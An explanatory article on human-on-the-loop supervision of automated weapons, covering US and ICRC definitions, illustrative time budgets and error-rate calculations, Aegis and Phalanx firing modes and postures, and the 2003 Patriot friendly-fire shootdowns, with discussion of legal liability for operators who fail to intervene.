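# Human-on-the-loop supervision of weapons and liability for failing to intervene

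## What it means to supervise a weapon that acts within seconds

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can override or stop it. Armed forces use it mostly against incoming missiles, rockets and mortar shells, which can arrive before a crew has decided whether to fire. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with such defences around bases and on vehicles. The person watching, called the supervisor (or the operator, if the same person also runs the equipment), must catch the weapon's mistakes, such as classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile. It is far from obvious that anyone can do this in a few seconds, or that a court should punish someone who failed to.

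### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a machine senses something, processes the data and acts. Scharre and Horowitz sort machines by where the person stands in relation to it. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the task and then waits, so a weapon cannot engage until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on alone while a person monitors it and can intervene if it fails. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. These categories don't depend on how sophisticated the machine is, since even a landmine, a very simple device, has no person in or on its loop.

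The difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" matters most when the person does nothing. A weapon that requires approval will not fire, but one that fires by itself will go ahead unless the operator stops it, so an operator's inaction can lead to someone's death.

Under the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and terminate engagements, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions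 Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates in-the-loop weapons with the semi-autonomous category and on-the-loop weapons with the operator-supervised one.

A weapon might satisfy the wording about unacceptable damage even if its operator can prevent the second mistaken shot but never the first, depending on how much damage a commander calls acceptable.

A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each engagement. A change of procedure could move the same drone from one category to the other. US policy does not rule out such a change, since it does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A targeting doctrine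 that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive, as Arms Control Today reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

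### Three things a supervisor cannot do without

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says effective supervision requires continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening.

A supervisor without situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what the weapon is doing and what is really out there, can only guess whether to press the switch, even if the switch works and there is a minute to spare. The ICRC gives the example of a pilot who takes over from an autopilot without a current picture of the flight, which can be catastrophic. A remote operator's awareness comes entirely through the interface, the screens and controls that Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the physical nexus between person and machine. If the screen shows an airliner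 as a missile, the operator has lost situational awareness without realizing it.

An operator may see what a weapon is doing but have too little time to stop it. Similarly, a driver who sees that a self-driving car is about to crash but cannot reach the brake soon enough has no more control than a passenger. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The best-known examples are the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

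A supervisor with good information still needs a means to intervene, which may be a communication link or a physical control. A switch that shuts down an entire battery also removes the defence against every other incoming missile, so a supervisor may hesitate to use it over one doubtful target. The supervisor needs much less certainty to use a control that cancels a single engagement. The ICRC warns that stopping at once can be more dangerous than waiting, since an aircraft, for example, cannot halt in mid-air.

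The three requirements also conflict with each other. More information on the screen takes longer to read, and Puscas argues that displays explaining an AI system's reasoning add complexity that can itself compromise human control. Time is the scarcest of the three in air defence.

### A time budget

The time budget is the time left for a human decision after subtracting the time taken by the machine's own work and the interceptor's flight. The figures here are illustrative assumptions and do not describe any real weapon.

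A radar detects a missile 24 km from a ship and heading straight for it. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 80 seconds. At 900 metres per second it arrives in about 27. Suppose that the system needs 10 seconds from detection to establish a track and classify it. Suppose also that the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 3 km out, since a hit any closer could still shower the ship with wreckage. Flying those 3 km takes the interceptor 5 seconds. The person's share, for a missile of speed *v*, is then

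(24 km − 3 km) / *v* − 5 s − 10 s.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection to impact | 80 s | 26.7 s |
| Missile's last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10 s | −3.3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Tracking and classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person | 55 s | 8.3 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the supervisor's time to intervene by more than five sixths, because classification and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. Detection range matters just as much. If the radar picks up the missile at 12 km, the supervisor has 15 seconds against the slower missile but minus 5 against the faster one, meaning the interceptor would have to launch before the system had finished classifying the target.

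A crew would also want time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses. If seeing the miss takes 2 seconds, a person still has 44.5 seconds against the slow missile in the 24 km case. Against the fast missile, the crew gets only one shot, because leaving time for a second would mean launching the first less than a second after detection, well before classification.

The supervisor gets even the 8.3 seconds in the table only if the weapon waits. An in-the-loop weapon has to wait, and the operator must approve the launch within that time or accept the hit. An on-the-loop weapon might fire as soon as it classifies the target, 10 seconds after detection, when the fast missile is 15 km away. The interceptor meets the missile 10 seconds later, 6 km from the ship. Firing early makes military sense because intercepting at 6 km is safer than at 3 km, but it leaves the supervisor no time between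 classification and launch. The supervisor can intervene only before classification, while the system is still building its track, or during the interceptor's flight, if the interceptor has an abort command.

The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to intervene, before an attack begins. It regards supervision as meaningful only if the person can act before the weapon fires, which is stricter than the US definition. In the example, a designer could build in a pause of up to 55 seconds for the slow missile and up to 8 for the fast one, but a fixed pause of 10 seconds would let the fast missile through. The supervisor also never knows for sure that the track is a missile. If it is a friendly aircraft, no impact is coming and there is no need to hurry, but the supervisor sees the same countdown.

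A supervisor with eight seconds has to notice the alert, read the display, check it against another source, decide and press a button. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that practice can speed up rule-of-thumb responses to a point, but not slow, reflective reasoning. Devitt proposes doing that reasoning beforehand, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients set out their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work through the weapon's behaviour in simulations slowed to human speed. On this view, the supervisor can at best apply a rule someone set earlier ("cancel if the second radar disagrees"), and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

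In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini are more willing to accept supervision in this setting. They describe five levels of human control, from a person selecting every target to a weapon that needs nobody after activation, with on-the-loop supervision as the fourth. They would normally require one of the first two, in which a person picks the target, but think the fourth might be acceptable for defending sites or vehicles with people in them, as the US Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome do. That exception depends on what the weapon protects, but the time budget suggests that it also matters whether the person holding the veto could ever use it.

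### Two kinds of warning and two kinds of error

A threat warning is a signal that an attack is coming. It may justify switching on a normally-off mode, which is an automatic firing mode that stays disabled until a person deliberately enables it for a limited time. A fault warning is any available evidence that the weapon system itself is in error, such as an alarm, a contradictory reading, or a defect the crew already knows about.

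An operator can have warning of a threat or of a fault, and people often don't specify which they mean. The difference matters because a threat warning is a reason to let the weapon fire, while a fault warning is a reason to stop it. Both can arrive together, because a malfunctioning radar can produce a convincing threat warning. The only warning of the fault is then evidence that conflicts with the radar, perhaps a second sensor that shows an empty sky. Warnings also leave different amounts of time to respond. Intelligence about a likely attack may come hours ahead, which leaves time to consider enabling the automatic mode. Evidence of a fault may appear with 3 seconds left, or it may have been in a maintenance bulletin for a month, in which case a supervisor who ignored the bulletin had far more than 8 seconds to act.

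A supervisor can err by letting a wrong engagement continue or by stopping a right one. A crew that cancels a correct interception may die as a result, though public argument tends to focus on mistaken shots. The Department of Defense allows for this in its definition of failure, where minimizing the risk means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and expressly does not mean never engaging.

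A supervisor deciding whether to stop an engagement has to weigh the harm done by a wrong engagement, *W*, against the harm that follows from stopping a right one, *R*. If *p* is the probability, on the evidence the supervisor has, that the engagement is wrong, stopping does less expected harm when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or when *p* exceeds *R* / (*R* + *W*). If the two harms are equal, the supervisor should stop at anything over 50%. If a missile strike would do nine times the harm of the mistaken shot, the threshold rises to 90%, and a supervisor who thinks the weapon is probably wrong, but is less than 90% sure, should still let it fire. If the mistaken shot would do nine times the harm of the missile strike, as it might with a full airliner at risk and a lightly crewed ship, the threshold falls to 10%. This calculation leaves out the law, which does not treat all these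 lives as interchangeable, but it shows that a bad outcome, even one preceded by a fault warning, doesn't prove that the supervisor chose badly.

Supervisors also misjudge *p*, often by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available contrary information, so a supervisor may see a contradictory reading and explain it away. Complacency is checking a machine less because one assumes it is working, so a supervisor may not look at the reading at all. The ICRC adds the "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility onto the machine as if it were a legitimate authority. Puscas lists under-trust as a risk alongside over-trust. An operator who has seen too many false alarms may cancel an attack that should go ahead.

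### From error to blame

Criminal liability depends on the person's state of mind. Legal systems word the categories differently, but in outline, a person acts intentionally if they mean to cause the harm, and recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and decide to accept it. A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, even if they were unaware of the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and they warn that with autonomous weapons it may sometimes be impossible to establish any of them.

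Suppose a weapon is about to fire at what it has classified as a missile, but a transponder reply on the supervisor's screen suggests the target is an airliner. A supervisor who recognizes the airliner and wants it destroyed acts with intent. One who realizes it may be an airliner and unjustifiably lets the weapon fire is reckless. One who never checks the reply, when a competent supervisor would have, is negligent. Automation bias is harder to classify. A supervisor affected by it sees the reply but dismisses it as a glitch because the machine is nearly always right. That person was aware of the evidence but perhaps never of the danger, which is negligence at most under the definitions above. A prosecutor might reply that nobody could read such a signal without seeing the danger. The answer would depend partly on how much time the supervisor had, because recklessness involves deciding to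 accept a risk, and someone still reading the display when the interceptor launches has not yet decided.

Moral blame has its own preconditions, which Devitt lists as autonomy, knowledge, the capability to make the decision, and consequences that the person could reasonably foresee. Several of these depend on what the armed force supplied long before the weapon fired, so it is hard to discuss the design of supervision separately from the fairness of punishment. Shootdowns, prosecutions and experiments bear on both. One question is what information, time and controls a supervisor needs to supervise the weapon in practice. Another is what makes a supervisor blameworthy for letting the weapon fire despite having all of these and evidence of an error.

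## Ship defences whose automatic modes stay off until needed

Since the early 1980s, US Navy warships have carried two defences that can fire without anyone approving the shot. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, links a ship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. Phalanx is a 20 mm Gatling gun with its own radar that fires at whatever gets past the missiles. The Navy tries to settle most questions about using these weapons before an attack starts. Crews normally leave the automatic modes off and enable them when they expect a fight.

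### Rules the captain approves in advance

A computer called Command and Decision runs Aegis according to rules the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each is in effect a short program that specifies which tracks (objects the radar is following) it covers and how much of an engagement the computer should carry out. Scharre watched a crew use doctrine statements at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018).

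| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Displays the track | Work out the shot and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM (for "Standard Missile") | Does more of the work | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits the doctrine | Nothing, though a person can stop it |

A captain can mix these modes, for example by requiring a sailor to act before the system fires at aircraft but letting the computer fire on its own at cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

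Accounts differ on whether a person must still engage the target under the third setting, Auto SM. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, agree with Scharre that a person must. But Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile defence programme, said in a 2021 interview for CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that "auto" can in some cases push the button itself. He may have been simplifying, or software versions may differ. Either way, a court might not be able to tell from a mode's name whether a sailor approved a shot or only failed to stop it.

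Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis begins considering the mission, the region and the intelligence, then recommends statements to the captain. Some are for when the crew can examine each threat. Others, called saturation doctrine, are for attacks too large for that. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he would test how the saturation statements overlapped, then group them so that one button activated them all. He thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, and they may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when the missiles arrive.

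Even when doctrine is active, no voltage can reach the weapons while the key to the Fire Inhibit Switch is set to red or removed, so they cannot fire. A crew arriving in a new region can therefore run its doctrine against real local traffic and see whether anything would have triggered it.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing. Galluch had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his own Aegis ship. He told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as the doctrine was tested and ready.

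Galluch's sailors tried the four settings in a simulator. The manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. For Auto-Special, the crew activated the doctrine but left the key on red until a target appeared. When the tactical action officer turned the key to green, the missiles launched within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned it back to red. In the last run, the crew pressed an abort button to destroy their own missile in flight.

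Auto-Special used this way is closer to having a human in the loop than its definition suggests, because turning the key for a particular target amounts to approving the shot. But in a saturation attack, with missiles arriving from several directions, the officer would have to leave the key on green, and turning it back to spare one aircraft of doubtful identity would disable every weapon on the ship. The abort button is a better veto in that case, but the crew has to press it before the interceptor reaches its target. Scharre was watching a demonstration for a visitor, which is better evidence of what the Navy teaches than of what a tired crew does in combat.

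Other automation can still run while Auto-Special is off. Other doctrine statements can send out identification queries, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and label tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. "Drop-track" doctrine removes apparent clutter, such as weather, from the display. A sailor who fires manually at a track that the software has wrongly labelled hostile is in the loop, but may just be confirming the software's mistake. If the software drops a real aircraft from the screen, the supervisor can't check it. Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. This gives the crew some protection if there is time.

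Druggan told CSIS that the commanding officer is accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship, and that "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap". This accountability is much broader than criminal guilt because it doesn't depend on what the captain knew about a particular target. It places responsibility on the person who approved the rules. Doctrine statements resemble the advance control directives that Devitt proposes, except that the captain is also aboard when the weapon fires. Patriot crews in 2003 chose among modes whose rules other people had written years earlier.

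### Phalanx and the hours before it is ready

Phalanx works much closer to the ship. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, describes it as a final protection when a threat is seconds from impact. According to the U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), the gun has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer finds the target, fires and works out whether the target has been destroyed. The operator can break off an engagement with an override, the hold-fire control.

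In automatic mode, Phalanx engages fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles. Its computer selects targets by their movement, including their speed and whether they are approaching the ship, and doesn't query their transponders, so it can target a friendly jet on the wrong course. The gun fires at least 50 rounds in the second an operator might take to press hold fire, so the decision to enable automatic mode matters more than the override.

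Navy training slides, apparently from the 1990s, show that a ship's weapons are normally not ready to fire. Under *Weapon Posture 3*, the strictest, used in home port and nearby waters, the captain holds the devices needed to fire the weapons, and making them ready may take several hours. Under *Weapon Posture 2*, used on routine deployment, the crew keeps these devices at hand but not installed, and needs several minutes to make the weapons ready. Under *Weapon Posture 1*, the most permissive, the devices are installed and the commander may allow automatic engagement, but someone must still take a further step before any weapon can fire.

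*Weapon System Postures* treats threat warnings and weapon postures as independent, although according to its notes, a heightened alert will probably lead ships to leave the restricted postures. The captain decides what posture a warning justifies. Captains seem to have had wide discretion, because *Transition Between Weapon Postures* reports that no superior had ever overridden one who raised readiness in a threatening environment.

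### Fifty armed hours instead of five thousand

The argument for normally-off modes begins with the fact that a person exercises judgement when activating the mode. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm their operators. A captain deciding whether to activate such a mode can work out hours ahead whether an attack is likely, where friendly aircraft will be flying and whether an airline route crosses the area, but nobody can know that early whether a particular track will be a missile.

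A mode that is on for less time also has fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a weapon makes one false engagement per 10,000 armed hours, meaning hours with automatic fire enabled. This rate and the figures in the table are illustrative.

| | Armed hours | False engagements per 10,000 armed hours | Expected false engagements | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on, ordinary rate | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% |
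| On only when needed, ordinary rate | 50 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| On only when needed, combat rate | 50 | 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The last row allows for the automatic mode being least reliable in combat, when there are decoys, jamming, and friendly aircraft returning damaged or off course. If these conditions raise the error rate twentyfold, most of the apparent hundredfold gain disappears. However, a ship that left the mode on throughout would go through the same 50 hours of combat. Its expected number of false engagements would be 4,950 hours at the ordinary rate plus 50 at the combat rate, or 0.495 + 0.1 = 0.595. Switching the mode off outside combat still prevents about five sixths of these.

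The Pentagon has held back an entire weapon for similar reasons. Work recounts that it never fielded LOCAAS, a small munition meant to search an area for ballistic missile launchers, because officials thought the risk of an unintended engagement was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

These savings have to be set against attacks that arrive while the mode is off. Let *q* be the expected number of attacks, during the 4,950 quiet hours, that would get through but that automatic fire would have stopped. With *W* and *R* again standing for the harm of a wrong engagement and of an unstopped attack, keeping the mode off does less expected harm if

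0.495 × *W* > *q* × *R*.

If the harms are equal, the crew should keep the mode off unless *q* exceeds 0.495. If a missile strike would do nine times the harm of a mistaken shot, the threshold falls to 0.055, or about one such attack in every 18 deployments. A captain in home waters can be fairly confident that the risk is lower than that, but a captain in the Persian Gulf in 1987 would have found it much harder to tell.

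### Accidents on both sides of the switch

An hourly error rate does not show the danger at the moment when a crew enables the weapon. In June 1996, during a Pacific exercise, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising with its Phalanx on a target towed by a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The gun shot down the A-6, but both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement area. Keeping the gun off for most of the day did not prevent this mistake. The officer could have held fire, since nobody was attacking the ship. Once the gun had locked on to the plane, though, the operator would have had to recognize the mistake almost at once.

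The crew of the frigate USS *Jarrett* had a much better reason to enable theirs. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS *Missouri*, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. According to the Pentagon's later account, the *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, two to three miles away, but nobody died. Some people have suspected, without evidence, that an operator fired by hand. If the official account is right, the crew could have prevented the firing by keeping the gun in manual mode while the *Missouri* was in its line of fire. Once the gun locked on, the operator had perhaps a second or two to intervene, and a hold-fire command can't recall rounds already in the air. The threat warning was correct but didn't cover how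 the gun would react to chaff.

A false warning can lead a crew to complete the arming procedure when there is no attack. In October 1992, officers on the carrier USS *Saratoga* woke a missile team without notice for a drill, and some of the team thought it was a real attack. They fired two missiles into the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, killing five people. The accident prompted the posture rules, according to the notes to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, which also record more than 15 major weapons accidents and incidents after the rules took effect. The sailors carried out each firing step because they believed the warning, and they would presumably have enabled an automatic mode just as readily.

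Under time pressure, a crew may treat even a lack of information as a sign of a threat. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual which cautions that identification equipment may be malfunctioning, and advises having friendly aircraft look at a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That may be a reasonable rule for a ship under attack, but it makes a broken transponder grounds for firing. Stress can also make people misread equipment that works, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they mistook an airliner for a fighter.

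A crew also has to remember to switch the mode off. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then treated the falling wreck as a continuing threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. The operator could in principle have vetoed the second burst, but only by pressing hold fire in the few seconds while the drone was falling. The Aegis crew guards against the same problem by turning the key back to red after every launch. The risk grows the longer a crew forgets. In the example, leaving the mode on for an extra ten hours at the combat rate adds 0.02 expected false engagements, four times as many as 50 quiet hours do. A timer could switch the mode off automatically, but it might do so in the middle of an attack.

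Leaving automatic defences off until a warning arrives works only as well as the intelligence behind the warning, and ships have been hit before their defences were switched on. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Even an active gun might not have saved the ship, since the superstructure may have blocked its view of the missiles. In July 2006, a Hezbollah missile killed four sailors on the Israeli corvette *Hanit*. The crew had no threat warning and had left the missile defences off because the navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon.

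The Navy acknowledges this drawback in *Weapon Postures & ROE*, which cautions that the restrictions "may impede ability to defend own ship". A ship on routine deployment needs several minutes to become ready, which is too long even for the slow missile in the earlier time budget. A ship with its weapons ready and only its doctrine off can respond much faster, as Galluch's crew did when it fired manually in well under a minute. That may be quick enough for the slow missile, but probably not for the fast one, which leaves a person about 8 seconds. Druggan told CSIS that supersonic sea-skimming missiles are now a central problem and hypersonic weapons a newer one.

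### Pressure to leave the mode on

The Navy's longest recent test began in late 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen started firing missiles and drones at warships and merchant ships in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded US naval forces in the region, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming ballistic missile. CNN reported that the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx in January 2024 against a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in a little over five seconds, which leaves no time for discussion, whatever mode the gun is in.

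A campaign like this undermines the assumption that a ship needs automatic fire for only 50 hours. If the threat lasts for months and a captain keeps the mode on for 1,000 hours, the combat rate gives an expected 2 false engagements. Friendly aircraft are also flying throughout, and in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Captains might still keep the mode off between raids, but they would have to switch it on and off repeatedly, with a new chance of a mistake each time.

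Some US commanders want to go further. In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he would like a system to identify a threat and then select the right interceptor itself. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* describes his aim as defences accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a person. His main reason was that he expected drone swarms to grow large enough to overwhelm current defences. He also put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy alone. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that command and control for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the US homeland, must make decisions without human input because of the timelines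 involved (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Phalanx is a precedent for this, but mostly for firing over open water. Defense One notes that a ship shooting at an incoming threat is unlikely to cause a disaster for bystanders, though it could. A drone defence near a city has airliners overhead and houses below, so *W* is larger and there are more things to mistake for a target. The large raids that Gainey expects make *R* larger too. Neither change settles whether the mode should stay on. A defence that is always on also lacks the advance judgement about conditions that the Navy relies on.

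Better identification could change the result. If it lowered the ordinary rate to one false engagement per million armed hours, leaving the mode on for the 4,950 quiet hours would add only about 0.005 expected false engagements. Assuming a false engagement does as much harm as a surprise attack, leaving the mode on would then be worthwhile if it stopped one such attack in every 200 deployments. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million, a navy would need about 3 million armed hours without a false engagement. The US had about 90 Aegis ships in 2021, according to Druggan, and all of them would have to run with the mode on continuously for nearly four years to accumulate those hours.

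Crews could collect those hours safely by running doctrine with the key on red, as they already do on arriving in a region, and recording each time the computer would have fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certification before the military awards a contract, so that the military and Congress have shared evidence of when a system is likely to fail. A certifier could use a log of the shots that a disabled weapon would have taken. But most of those hours would be in peacetime, so they wouldn't show how much combat raises the error rate.

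## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Ten days later, an officer responded to a false warning by ordering a battery to ready its launchers, and the battery shot down the F/A-18. The F/A-18 case is a rare combat test of keeping a weapon on standby until a warning arrives.

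### Two settings that decide who fires

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a compartment on a truck, each watching a radar screen. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, started working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In either mode, it can fire only if its launchers are ready rather than on standby.

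| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator halts it |

A crew can prevent a mistaken shot by choosing semi-automatic mode, keeping the launchers on standby, questioning how the computer has classified a track, or halting the engagement before launch. An operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is mostly all-or-nothing, giving an operator few chances to influence how the computer handles a particular track.

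According to Hawley, Patriot's developers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for direct human control. The Army thought the results were excellent, though congressional investigators later disagreed. Hawley says this belief led to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on" the automatic mode. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

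### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes an RAF inquiry that drew on the aircraft's data recorder and British and American witness statements.

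The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew. The computer's criteria included the track's flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification query. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. An aircraft descending towards Ali Al Salem fitted them. The inquiry thought much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

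The Patriot crew queried the track and got no answer. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted query and reply, was working, but the Tornado's wasn't. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before engine start and found nothing wrong, yet there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The inquiry found that the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The RAF had procedures for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the Tornado's crew didn't know that theirs had.

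All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery had not loaded them. If the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, Mode 1 would not have helped either. The inquiry still considered the missing codes a contributory factor, and suspected that poor communications had made them harder to obtain. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had known more about the air traffic.

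The crew had about a minute to decide, far more than the eight seconds in the earlier example of a fast missile. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But a crew who believed the symbol would have thought that waiting meant risking their own lives.

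According to a press report reposted in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time". That works out at 960 miles an hour, which seems much too fast for an aircraft coming in to land. Perhaps the minute was the time a missile would have taken. If so, the computer's mistake also made the decision look more urgent than it was.

Accounts differ on whether a person fired. Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, says in Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* that the operators in the friendly-fire incidents saw on a screen that the weapon would fire if they did nothing, and they did nothing. But the Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. The ministry's account is probably more reliable on this point because the inquiry had witness statements.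 Roff's description fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. If the ministry is right, the crew were in the loop, and requiring their approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Hawley says that after the Tornado shootdown, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before anything could fire.

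On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. US Central Command later published a summary of its investigation of the shootdown. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected the track and decided that the missile was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident that the other was correct.

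The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making the launchers ready was enough to start an engagement. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

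The official findings mostly support this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as finding that the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles then launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, also describes an order to bring the launchers up, which in effect "cocked the gun". Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but had left by 2 April and relied on unnamed sources for that night. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered two missiles launched, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire, but together the accounts make it very likely that the launchers were on standby and that an order to ready them, prompted by a false track, let the automatic mode fire.

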